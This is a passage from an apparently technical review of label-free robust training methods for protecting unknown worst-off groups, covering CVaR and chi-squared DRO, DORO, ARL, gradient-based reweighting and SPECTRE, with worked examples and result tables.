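Here (x)₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the best threshold η is the loss that separates the worst-served fraction from everyone else. A developer can minimise over θ and η together.

A smaller tail is harder to estimate precisely. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that estimating CVaR over the worst fraction α of cases can take about 1/α times as much data as estimating an average equally well, or about ten times as much when α = 0.1. Labels wouldn't remove the need for more data, since a labelled group with a tenth of the population also supplies only a tenth of the data.

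### A limit on the variance of the weights

Hashimoto and colleagues use a different uncertainty set. Let P be the distribution of the data and Q another distribution, and let L be the ratio of Q's probability to P's, which acts as a weight on each example. The mean of L under P is always 1. The chi-squared divergence is

D(Q‖P) = E_P[(L − 1)²]

which is the variance of the weights. The ball of radius r contains every Q for which this variance is at most r. CVaR puts a ceiling on each weight, whereas the chi-squared ball allows a few very large weights as long as the variance stays within the limit.

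How large must the ball be to contain a group with share α? The population is a mixture of that group and everyone else, so no example can be more than 1/α times as common in the group as in the population, and L never exceeds 1/α. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that (L − 1)² is at most (1/α − 1)² everywhere, and use that as the radius. A smaller radius is enough. Let P_k be the group's distribution. Then

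E_P[L²] = E over P_k of L ≤ 1/α, so D(P_k‖P) = E_P[L²] − 1 ≤ 1/α − 1

For α = 0.2 this gives a radius of 4, compared with 16 in the paper. No smaller radius would work in general, because the divergence is exactly 1/α − 1 when the group's examples never resemble anyone else's. For groups larger than half the population, the paper's radius is smaller than this one and may not be large enough. This does no harm in practice, because the developer sets the radius by the smallest group, which can't exceed half the population if there are at least two groups.

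If no weight exceeds 1/α, the variance of the weights is at most 1/α − 1. The CVaR set therefore lies inside the chi-squared ball of that radius, so the CVaR bound is never looser than the chi-squared bound. Hashimoto and colleagues preferred the chi-squared ball because it was easy to optimise and did better in their tests than other balls of the same general kind.

### The threshold form and its constant

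Searching a ball of distributions sounds difficult, but a short derivation turns it into a search for one number. For any threshold η and any Q in the ball,

E_Q[ℓ] = η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)]

≤ η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)₊]

≤ η + √E_P[L²] × √E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]

≤ η + √(1 + r) × √E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]

The first line holds because L has a mean of 1, and the second because dropping negative terms can only raise the total. The third follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last holds because E_P[L²] is 1 plus the variance of L. Duchi and Namkoong show that the best choice of η makes this bound equal to the worst-case loss over the ball.

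Hashimoto and colleagues give the constant as √(1 + 2r), but it should be √(1 + r). They take the formula from Duchi and Namkoong, whose definition of the divergence includes a factor of ½, so a radius of r allows a variance of 2r. Hashimoto and colleagues define the divergence without the ½, so the same radius allows a variance of only r.

| For α = 0.2 | As printed | Sufficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
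| Radius r | 16 | 4 |
| Constant | √33 ≈ 5.74 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |

With the smaller radius, the constant is 1/√α. Both differences make the method more cautious. A developer who entered 20% as the size of the smallest group would get the printed constant of √33, which is the right one for α = 1/33. The model would then be trained to protect groups as small as 3%. The guarantee still holds, but the model's average performance is lower than it needs to be.

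### Training on the excess

For a fixed threshold η, the constant drops out and the training problem is

minimise over θ: E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]

Examples with losses below η have no effect. The others pull on the model in proportion to how far their loss exceeds η, so an example with twice the excess gets twice the weight. In the running example, a higher threshold moves the answer towards the worst-group optimum:

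| Threshold η | θ | Majority loss | Minority loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.325 | 0.105 | 0.456 |
| 0.1 | 0.386 | 0.149 | 0.377 |
| 0.2 | 0.460 | 0.212 | 0.291 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the threshold η is above 0.25, a range of values of θ keeps everyone's loss below it, and training doesn't favor any of them. To find the right threshold, the developer trains at several values of η and compares the full bound, including its constant. With α = 0.1, the constant is √10, and the bound is lowest at η = 0.25, where it equals the true worst-group loss. For convex losses, a simple search finds this threshold. For other models, Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the developer can tune η instead, in which case the constant matters less.

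### When badly served users leave

The method was originally designed to stop a feedback loop in which users leave because the model serves them badly, and retraining then makes the model even worse for their group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* calls this a sampling feedback loop.

Hashimoto and colleagues model the number of users in each group over a series of rounds. From one round to the next, a group keeps a share of its users and gains a fixed number of newcomers. The share who stay falls as the group's loss rises.

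The paper's two groups are at −1 and +1, with squared loss and a retention rate of e^(−loss). When the groups are equal in size, θ is 0, both losses are 1, and 37% of users stay each round. If the group at +1 happens to have 1% more users than usual and the other group 1% fewer, average-loss training moves θ to 0.01. The larger group's loss falls to about 0.98 and the smaller group's rises to about 1.02, which changes their retention rates by about 2% in opposite directions. Among the users who stay, the larger group is now 3% above its usual number and the smaller group 3% below. Newcomers join both groups in equal numbers and make up the other 63% of users, which reduces the imbalance to 0.37 × 3%, or about 1.1%. The imbalance has therefore grown by a tenth in one round, and the next round starts with this larger imbalance.

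Hashimoto and colleagues prove a general version of this. A fair balance between groups is unstable if a small change in the groups' shares changes their losses a lot, users respond strongly to those losses, and too few newcomers arrive to offset that response. Under absolute error, there is no limit to how sensitive the losses are to the shares, because θ jumps to the larger group's value at the slightest imbalance, so no retention rule in their model can keep the balance stable.

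Worst-group training would leave θ at 0 whatever the groups' sizes. Both groups would then keep 37% of their users, and newcomers would reduce a 1% imbalance to 0.37% in the next round. CVaR training does the same without group labels, as long as α is no more than twice the smaller group's share.

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model predicts the same value for every user. The true value is 1 for 70% of users and 0 for the other 30%. Each round, the worse-served group's share of users falls by a tenth of the difference between the two groups' losses, and the other group's share rises by the same amount. If the developer retrains on the current users every round, the minority's share falls from 30% to 26%, 21%, 15%, 9% and then 0.2%. If the model predicted 0.5 instead, the two groups' losses would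 be equal and the minority's share would stay at 30%.

Whether a fairness rule breaks the loop depends on why people leave. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, prove that under fairly general conditions a group whose share starts to fall keeps losing share. When users leave because of errors, equalising the groups' losses prevents this, but equalising selection rates or false positive rates doesn't, since the groups can still have different error rates. If applicants left because of rejections instead, equal losses would not be the right target.

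Hashimoto and colleagues also give conditions under which their method keeps every group above the assumed minimum share, α. The worst-case loss has to stay low enough for each group to keep enough users. For example, suppose α is 20%, a group supplies half of the newcomers, and no group ever keeps more than 90% of its users in a round. The group then stays above 20% if it keeps at least 75% of its users each round. To check this, the developer would need to know how users respond to losses, and Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

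The guarantee concerns a group's share, but the model itself may never settle, because repeated DRO isn't guaranteed to converge in general, as Jin and colleagues point out. They propose adding a multiple of the mean squared loss, E[ℓ²], to the average loss. This method also needs no group labels, and they prove that retraining then converges if the data doesn't respond too strongly to the model. In the running example, however, this penalty can't move θ beyond 0.325, no matter how heavily the developer weights it, because E[ℓ²] is the objective with η = 0.

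### One simulation and one survey

Hashimoto and colleagues first tried the method on the simulated task in which average-loss training had almost eliminated one of two groups after 500 rounds. The best line for separating the two classes in one group did no better than guessing in the other, but a third line worked well for both. In each round, 1,000 users joined each group, and existing users left at a rate equal to their group's error rate. With average-loss training, the minority's accuracy dropped sharply after about 300 rounds in most runs. With DRO, set to assume that the smallest group made up 20% of the data, it stayed at about 80%. When the minority was only 1% of the data, its accuracy was still about 75%. Other assumed sizes below 50% gave similar results, so the error in the constant probably made little difference here.

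In the second test, people used autocomplete systems that the researchers had built from 366,361 tweets. Earlier work had sorted the tweets by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard-American English. Each system predicted the next word from the previous one. The researchers made five mixtures of the dialects, in which African-American English made up between 10% and 90% of the tweets. They trained ten systems, one with average loss and one with DRO on each mixture. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system and then filled in a survey. Fifty workers tested each combination of system and dialect, for a total of 1,000 responses.

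For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for the majority dialect.

The survey answers came from real workers, but the researchers simulated the changes over time. No one used the systems for several rounds, and no system learned from the workers who said they would stay. The researchers interpolated between the five mixtures to estimate satisfaction and retention at every mixture, then ran their model of the feedback loop on those estimates. "Retention" was the share of workers who said they would use the suggestions for their own writing, and the satisfaction score came from a question about how happy workers were with the paid task as a whole. Workers didn't have to speak the dialect they typed. The results are encouraging about how DRO changes suggestions for minority text,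 but they are much weaker evidence about whether minority users would stay.

With DRO, satisfaction was even higher for the minority dialect than for the majority one. The workers' comments suggested they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The training loss doesn't reflect this preference, so bounding a group's loss doesn't quite bound how badly the system serves that group.

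The researchers didn't use dialect labels to train the model with DRO, but they needed them to find out whether DRO had helped the minority. A company with no group data could train a model the same way but couldn't check whether the minority had benefited.

### Guessing the size of the smallest group

The developer can't tell from unlabelled data how small the smallest relevant group is, and so has to assume a value of α. If α is too large, smaller groups lose their guarantee, as the minority did in the running example with α = 0.5. If α is too small, training concentrates on a handful of difficult examples. *Just Train Twice* (2021) treats α as a setting to tune, so the developer still has to decide what to tune it on.

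Duchi and Namkoong propose two substitutes for group labels. The first is to sort the training data by outcome into five equal parts, hold back a fifth of each part, and choose the setting with the lowest loss on the worst of the five held-back sets. The second is to use a small extra dataset from any subpopulation on which the model performs worse than average. In their simulations, this worked well even for rare groups unlike the one in the extra dataset. But someone still has to identify such a subpopulation and collect data on it, which requires some of the knowledge the method was supposed to do without.

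### When the worst-served people are not a group

The bound is close to the worst group's loss when people within a group have similar losses and the groups differ from each other. It can be loose when losses vary a lot within groups.

Suppose, as in the example with fixed weights, that the minority's true values vary around 1 with a variance of 0.2, and that five of the ten people have a value of about 1.45 and the other five about 0.55. The worst-group optimum is θ = 0.6, where both groups have a loss of 0.36. The ten people with the highest losses there are the five with high values and five from the majority, and their mean loss is 0.54. CVaR training with α = 0.1 therefore raises θ to about 0.72, halfway between the majority's value and the high minority value. The minority's loss falls to 0.28 and the majority's rises to 0.52, so the majority is now the worst-off group. The worst-off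 group still has a lower loss than under average-loss training, which would leave the minority with a loss of 1.01.

Duchi and Namkoong prove that when every group has the same amount of random variation around its own mean, the CVaR answer approaches the one that is best for the worst-off group as α shrinks towards zero. CVaR goes wrong in the example because the groups vary unequally, and extreme individuals in the more varied group dominate the tail.

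Hashimoto and colleagues describe an even less helpful case, in which a group that does well on average contains a small set of people with very high losses. If that set is as large as the assumed smallest group, DRO targets their losses, even though their group was never the worst off.

### Predictions that are simply right or wrong

For yes-or-no decisions, the natural loss is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that label-free DRO has a serious weakness with this loss, because the worst-case loss depends only on how many errors there are, not on who suffers them. The worst-case distribution puts extra weight on the examples with the highest losses, which here are the errors, and every error has the same loss.

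CVaR is the simplest case. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that a model with an overall error rate e has

CVaR at level α = min{1, e/α}

For the chi-squared ball, raising the share of errors from e to q gives the weights a variance of (q − e)² / (e(1 − e)). The worst-case error rate is therefore e + √(r e(1 − e)), up to a maximum of 1. Now compare two models on a hundred people, of whom twenty belong to a minority:

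| Model | Minority errors (of 20) | Majority errors (of 80) | Overall error | Worst-group error | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Chi-squared, r = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 3 | 9 | 12% | 15% | 60% | 77% |

Model B is far better for the worst-off group, but model A scores better on both label-free measures because it makes two fewer errors in total. Both bounds are valid for both models but don't help in choosing between them.

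Hu and colleagues prove that the same ordering holds for a broad family of balls, including the chi-squared one. As long as the worst-case loss is below 1, it ranks models in the same order as ordinary error. Once it reaches 1, the worst case consists only of errors, and every model with a higher error rate also scores 1. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) points out that if no available model has an error rate below α, all of them have a CVaR of 1 and count as equally good.

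Zero-one loss has no useful slope, so developers usually train on a smooth substitute that also reflects how confident a wrong answer is. Hu and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no classification, any solution that label-free DRO converges to is also a solution of average-loss training with a steeper loss, which penalises large losses more heavily. A steeper loss can change the model, as it did in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, where one straight line had to serve two groups, but it doesn't guarantee fewer errors in the worst-off group. Regression problems such as the running example avoid this difficulty because the developer trains on the loss that matters in use.

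Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, grouping examples by their correct class. They measured the error rate under the worst shift in class proportions within a fixed limit. Label-free DRO did worse than average-loss training on five datasets, the same on one and better on two. DRO with the groups specified had the lowest error on seven and practically tied with average-loss training on the eighth. The table gives four of the results in per cent.

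| Data | Average-loss | DRO without groups | DRO with groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (income) | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter (letter recognition) | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage (satellite images) | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

The comparison favours the third method, since its training targeted the kind of shift that the test measured. Still, it shows how much the missing group information would help. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers could also group data by the time or place of collection, which they are more likely to have on record than demographic data.

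Zhai and colleagues keep the label-free setting but change the model, which picks one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. If five classifiers are each right 90% of the time, and at least four of them are right on every example, nobody faces an error probability above 20%. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.2, compared with 1 for any one of the classifiers alone, and the overall error rate is still 10%. Every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population therefore has an error rate of at most 20%. The drawback is that a person's result depends partly on chance, which might be acceptable for autocomplete but would be hard to defend in a loan decision.

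### Why the method is unsuitable for loans

Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. The concern there is usually for particular groups that have faced discrimination in the past, and the people DRO singles out may not belong to them. They may be applicants whose repayment is hard to predict, or people whose records are wrong, since a false record can also produce a high loss. The method uses only losses, so it cannot distinguish these people from a disadvantaged minority.

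## How can training tell a disadvantaged group from noisy data?

Suppose a clerical error changes the recorded values of ten majority members in the running example from 0 to −3. The records now contain eighty people at 0, ten at 1 and ten at −3. Average-loss training gives the mean, θ = −0.2, and the minority's loss is 1.44. CVaR training with α = 0.1 gives θ = −1, because the ten highest losses come from the false records when θ is above −1 and from the minority when θ is below −1. The minority's loss rises to 4, and even the majority, whose real values are all 0, has a loss of 1.

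Group labels limit the damage from the false records, which then affect only the majority's mean loss. The worst-group optimum is then θ = 0, where the minority's loss is 1.

But if the ten values of −3 were correct and belonged to a third group, θ = −1 would be the best answer for the worst-off group. The right model depends on whether the records are true, and we can't tell that from the hundred numbers. To protect unknown groups from noisy data, a method has to assume something about how false records differ from true records of badly served people.

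### Discarding the highest losses

Hashimoto and colleagues had left open whether an algorithm could protect unknown groups and also withstand outliers, meaning records far from the rest. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proposed an answer based on the assumption that false records have even higher losses than members of a neglected group. At each step, its algorithm sets aside the fraction ε of examples in a batch with the highest losses, then applies CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest. An example that was set aside can count again later if its loss falls.

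The next table applies this to the running example, with α = 0.1 throughout.

| Training | Correct records: θ | Correct records: minority loss | Ten false records: θ | Ten false records: minority loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss | 0.1 | 0.81 | −0.2 | 1.44 |
| Worst-group, with labels | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | 4 |
| DORO, ε = 5% | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | 4 |
| DORO, ε = 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

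With ε = 10%, DORO removes exactly the false records and finds the right answer. If the records are all correct, however, the same setting removes the minority, which ends up worse off than under average-loss training. With ε = 5%, half of the false records remain, which is enough to keep θ at −1. Zhai and colleagues write that ε only has to be at least as high as the real share of outliers. This condition is enough for their theorems, but a developer who sets ε high to be safe may remove the disadvantaged group.

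Their main guarantee for groups is also weak. Let σ² be an upper limit on the mean squared loss. If every group has a share of at least α, they prove that no group's loss exceeds the larger of

3 × (CVaR after trimming) and (3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

But a group's squared losses can't average more than σ²/α, so its mean loss is at most σ/√α under any model. For α = 0.1, the second term in the guarantee exceeds this limit when ε is more than about 1.1%. The guarantee then holds for every model, so it is no reason to prefer DORO.

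Training may also fail to find the best solution. In the example with ten false records and ε = 10%, the objective has a second low point at θ = −1.5. If training starts below −1, the minority has the highest losses, so the algorithm sets the minority aside and settles between the majority and the false records. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that DORO's algorithm has no proven limit on its error or running time. They prove such limits for another method, even when an adversary replaces a share ε of the training data with anything. Its error grows with √ε. However, the method uses a Wasserstein ball, and for the linear models they study, DRO over that ball is the same as average loss plus a penalty on parameter size, so the method gives no extra weight to people with high losses.

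The experiments in *DORO* are more encouraging than its theory. On the Compas data about reoffending, both kinds of DRO had lower accuracy than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Zhai and colleagues then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. On the remaining data, DRO was accurate and stable. The removed records belonged to the people whom an ordinary model predicted worst, and DRO is meant to help such people, so this result doesn't show that the records were wrong. In a more convincing test, the researchers reversed 20% of the outcomes in the cleaned data. Average-loss training became only slightly worse, while DRO again became inaccurate and unstable.

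They also compared worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on three datasets. CivilComments consists of online comments, and the task is to recognise toxic ones.

| Data | Average-loss | CVaR | CVaR with trimming | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with trimming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compas | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

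Trimming helped in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.7 points, though some of these gains are within the margin of error. The researchers chose among models using validation data with group labels. They also tried several ways of choosing without labels and found none of them satisfactory. On CelebA, trimming worked best with α = 0.25, but the smallest of the sixteen groups made up only 0.8% of the data, and the CVaR bound doesn't cover groups that small at this setting.

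### A minimum weight for everyone

Blind Pareto Fairness, which Martinez, Bertran and colleagues introduced in 2021, doesn't discard anyone. *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification* (Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as training against the worst possible division of people into two groups, subject to a minimum group size. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that it also keeps a small positive weight on every example. This minimum weight prevents a problem with CVaR, under which a model can serve people outside the tail worse than necessary without affecting the objective.

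Mixing in some average-loss training offers little protection from false records. Suppose a share c of the total weight is spread evenly over all hundred people and the rest goes to the ten with the highest losses. With the ten false records, the best θ stays at −1 until c exceeds 71%, at which point the method is mostly average-loss training.

### Looking for errors that form a pattern

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, instead expect errors on a neglected group to occur close together in the data, for instance among applicants from one district who repaid their loans, and false records to be scattered. A group is computationally identifiable if some model in a chosen class can pick out exactly its members from their features and outcomes. A simpler class can identify a group only if the pattern is more obvious.

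Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) trains two models in turn. The learner makes the predictions. The adversary takes a person's features and outcome as input and produces a number fᵢ between 0 and 1, which determines the person's weight:

λᵢ = 1 + n fᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼ

The learner then lowers the weighted loss Σᵢ λᵢℓᵢ, and the adversary changes its own parameters to raise it. The weights have a mean of 2, so half the total weight is always spread evenly and the adversary distributes the other half. A very flexible adversary could give every false record its own high weight, which would make ARL little better than CVaR. Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary worked best on their fairly small datasets.

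For example, suppose that the hundred people live in two areas. The east has twenty residents, made up of the whole minority and ten majority members, one of whom has a false record. The other nine false records are among the eighty people in the west. If the adversary's only input is the area, it can't put extra weight on the false records without also putting it on the correct records in the same area. Training then gives θ ≈ −0.05, and the minority's loss is 1.09 instead of 4.

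The actual ARL adversary also takes the outcome as input, which would undo the benefit. All the false records have the same unusual value of −3, so a linear adversary can single them out as easily as the minority, and θ returns to −1. False records are harder to single out when outcomes are yes or no, because a false "yes" has the same value as a true one. But the adversary could still find errors that follow a pattern. If officials wrongly recorded outcomes mainly in one district, for example, it could find that district and make the learner focus on the officials' mistakes.

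### What ARL achieved

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on three datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and removed race and sex from the inputs. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person with a positive outcome above a random person with a negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table compares ARL with average-loss training and chi-squared DRO, all tuned for overall AUC, with results averaged over ten runs.

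| Data | Group | Average-loss | Chi-squared DRO | ARL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (income) | Smallest | 0.875 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| Adult (income) | Worst-off | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school) | Smallest | 0.824 | 0.729 | 0.832 |
| LSAC (law school) | Worst-off | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| Compas (reoffending) | Smallest | 0.774 | 0.704 | 0.785 |
| Compas (reoffending) | Worst-off | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

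The most impressive result, a rise in AUC from 0.875 to 0.942 on Adult, is for a small group that was not the worst off. The worst-off group gained only 0.014. Chi-squared DRO also achieved most of the smallest group's gain on Adult, so ARL's advantage over DRO is much clearer on the other two datasets, where DRO did badly. On Compas, ARL did not clearly improve on average-loss training, and the worst-off group's AUC was slightly lower.

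Lahoti and colleagues attribute the poor result on Compas partly to unreliable records and partly to the difficulty of identifying groups. A linear model predicting race from the features and outcomes was right for 90% of people in Adult and 94% in LSAC, but only 61% in Compas. For sex, it was right for 84% in Adult, 58% in LSAC and 78% in Compas. These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how common each group is. Roughly 85% of the people in Adult are white, so a model that always predicted "white" would be almost as accurate as the linear one. The explanation for Compas is plausible, but three datasets are too few to confirm it.

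The adversary also seems to have found something other than demographic groups. On Adult, it gave high weights to everyone with a high income, the rarer outcome in this dataset, even when the learner's prediction was already right. When Lahoti and colleagues instead used group labels to set fixed weights, with each group weighted by the inverse of its share, the smallest group's AUC on Adult was 0.883. It rose to 0.932 when they based the weights on both group and outcome. Much of the gain may therefore have come from correcting an imbalance between outcomes.

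They also compared ARL with a method that used group labels to penalise gaps in false positive rates. That method reduced the gaps, but on Adult its AUC for the worst-off group was 0.835, lower than under average-loss training. On LSAC its AUC for the worst-off group was 0.805, slightly higher than ARL's.

In two further tests, the researchers altered the Adult training data but not the test data. In the first, they varied the share of women, and ARL gave women a higher AUC than DRO or average-loss training at every share. In the second, they reversed outcomes at random. ARL and DRO with α = 0.2 did about equally well when fewer than 20% of the outcomes were wrong, but DRO became much worse above that level. ARL's performance also fell as the noise increased, so its simple adversary reduces the problem of false records but doesn't remove it.

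### Using gradients instead of losses

An example's gradient is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters would raise that example's loss fastest. Two people with equal losses can have very different gradients, and the intrinsic reweighting method in *Alpha and Prejudice* uses this extra information. It first computes the mean gradient of the worst-served fraction α, which we can call g. An example with gradient gᵢ then gets a weight proportional to

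max(0, gᵢ · g)

where the dot product is large when the two gradients point the same way. A person outside the tail gets weight if learning from that person would also help people in the tail. A person inside the tail gets none if their gradient points elsewhere.

In the running example with false records, only those ten records get any weight at θ = −0.2, because everyone else would benefit from a higher θ. Gradients alone therefore can't tell a disadvantaged group from noisy data. To address this, Li, Yao and colleagues propose a variant that clusters the gradients and removes isolated examples. It would remove a single strange record but keep ten identical errors, because they form a dense cluster. They also warn that clustering a small batch could misclassify minority members as outliers.

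The next table gives their worst-group accuracy results in per cent. The last column is for a method that used group labels in training.

| Data | CVaR | Blind Pareto Fairness | Intrinsic reweighting | With group labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 69.9 | 76.9 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Law School | 57.1 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 78.7 |
| Compas | 48.8 | 56.4 | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| CelebA | 64.8 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.6 |

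Intrinsic reweighting came close to the method with labels, but the comparison leaves out average-loss training, so it doesn't show whether any of the methods improved on it. CVaR's overall accuracy on Adult was 75%, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

The researchers also used group labels to set α to the true share of the smallest group. They suggest that a developer could estimate this share without learning anyone's group. The developer asks each person whether they belong to the group, and the person flips a coin before answering. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and let the second flip decide the answer. If a share β of people answer yes, the estimate is α = 2β − ½, so 30% answering yes would imply that the group makes up 10% of the population. The developer still has to know which group to ask about.

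*Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines gradients with an ARL-style adversary. The method links each example to the few others with the most similar gradients and computes its weight from the whole neighbourhood, so a false record with ordinary neighbours can't easily get an extreme weight. On Compas, the worst-off group's AUC was 0.41 with average-loss training, 0.44 with ARL and 0.45 with the new method. Overall AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.57. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.50, so none of these models was useful for the worst-off group. When the researchers falsified 10% of the outcomes, the new method lost less performance than the others. But they also scored the models against the false outcomes, so the scores partly reward agreement with errors.

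### Learning the groups themselves

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train a model to divide people into groups. This group classifier uses features but not outcomes, and it assigns each person to one of several prediction models. They train the classifier and prediction models together, aiming for each group to have no more errors under its own model than under a single model for everyone or any other group's model.

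If outcomes are wrong at random, the group classifier has no feature it can use to put the affected records into one group. In the running example, a feature that separated the minority would let the minority's model predict 1 regardless of what happened to the majority's records. On the Compas arrest data, using two learned groups gave an overall accuracy of 65.7%, compared with 63.8% for a single model.

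However, the method's promise applies only to the groups it learns, which may not match any legally protected group. The model could perform poorly for a protected group that makes up a small part of a learned group. The method's aims also concern harm relative to other available models, so they don't require the lowest possible loss for the worst-off group.

SURE, a method that Barrainkua and colleagues summarise, searches for regions of the feature space where the risk of unfair errors is statistically significant and raises the weights there. The significance test makes SURE less likely to treat a few strange records as a region, but for the same reason it can miss a small group.

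### Limiting the worst case with waves

Reweighting methods can put a lot of weight on a few records. SPECTRE, the method that Barrainkua and colleagues propose, rules this out by limiting how far certain averages may move. The averages are of wave-like functions of a person's features x, called random Fourier features:

cos(ω · x) and sin(ω · x)

Each ω is a random frequency, and the method uses separate copies of the waves for each outcome. Let Φⱼ be one of these functions, sⱼ its standard deviation and N the number of training examples. The uncertainty set contains every distribution Q that satisfies

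|E_Q[Φⱼ] − (mean of Φⱼ in the data)| ≤ λ₀ sⱼ/√N for every j

SPECTRE's set of distributions limits how far certain averages can shift, which normally rules out putting heavy weight on a few unusual records. The set can still include people unlike anyone in the training data, which is impossible by reweighting alone. It is also not one of the balls covered by Hu and colleagues' theorem, so SPECTRE can train on the zero-one loss without becoming ordinary error minimisation.

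The developer controls the typical frequency with a setting σ. Slow waves capture only broad patterns, while fast waves also capture noise. Barrainkua and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data where a minority of 10% needs a more complicated rule than the majority. Worst-group accuracy was 53% at the lowest σ, 80% at an intermediate value and 47% at the highest. The test data had only about thirty minority members, so one prediction changes these figures by about 3 points. Without group labels, the developer can choose σ and λ₀ by overall accuracy or by the error rate for the worse-predicted outcome.

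The limits on the averages are very tight. With 10,000 examples and Barrainkua and colleagues' starting value of λ₀ = 0.3, no average may move by more than 0.003 standard deviations, so a minority whose features differ noticeably from everyone else's will usually lie outside the set. SPECTRE therefore gives no bound on the error of an unknown group, whereas CVaR does. Barrainkua and colleagues describe their method as a stand-in for worst-group training, and they need group labels to compute bounds for particular groups.

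### Are these methods blind to race and sex?

Unlike CVaR, a method that must also ignore false records needs some way to distinguish them from a neglected group, such as a shared region of features or similar gradients. Such a method can reliably help a protected group only if the model's errors on that group form a pattern the method can detect. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee any benefit to a group whose membership isn't reflected in the features and outcomes.

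Finding a group's pattern may not be enough to predict its outcomes well. When Barrainkua and colleagues trained a separate model on each racial group in the Compas data, the models still predicted poorly for most of the groups. If the available features are only weakly related to a group's outcomes, giving its members more weight can't help much.

Because these methods depend on patterns, calling them "blind" is misleading. They don't require a record of anyone's race or sex, but several work best when other data reveal it. Lahoti and colleagues deliberately exploit such correlations. Luo and colleagues count it as an advantage that gradients can reveal demographic groups better than the original features do. Their proof covers features and errors as a pair, but a gradient is the product of the two, so it is zero whenever the error is zero, whatever the features are.

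Cai and colleagues removed the sensitive attribute, which was race for the Compas arrest data, before training, but non-white men under 45 were still much more common in one of the two learned groups, and non-white women aged 25 to 45 in the other. The group classifier is also used after training, so people of different races may more often get their predictions from different models. ARL's adversary is used only during training.

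Barrainkua and colleagues see ethical and legal problems in building a classifier to predict people's sensitive attributes, and Luo and colleagues note that US health privacy rules restrict indirect inference as well as direct access. ARL doesn't explicitly predict race, because its adversary produces only a weight, but this leaves the developer not knowing which groups receive higher weights. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to evaluate without group data.

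## How well do these methods work in tests?

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, often against an ordinary neural network. These results don't show whether a better ordinary model would have helped the worst-off group just as much. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) tested this on tabular data (records arranged in rows and columns) and had no new method to promote.

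### Decision trees against robust methods

Gardner and colleagues compared 17 types of model on eight datasets, including Adult, Compas and German Credit, and tried more than 340,000 configurations. The robust methods included group DRO, as well as CVaR DRO and chi-squared DRO, each with and without trimming. Other methods, such as those of Agarwal and colleagues and Hardt and colleagues, aimed at parity. The ordinary models included logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a person's features into a probability, and tree ensembles, which combine the answers of many decision trees. Each tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions. Gardner and colleagues trained the trees only for average performance.

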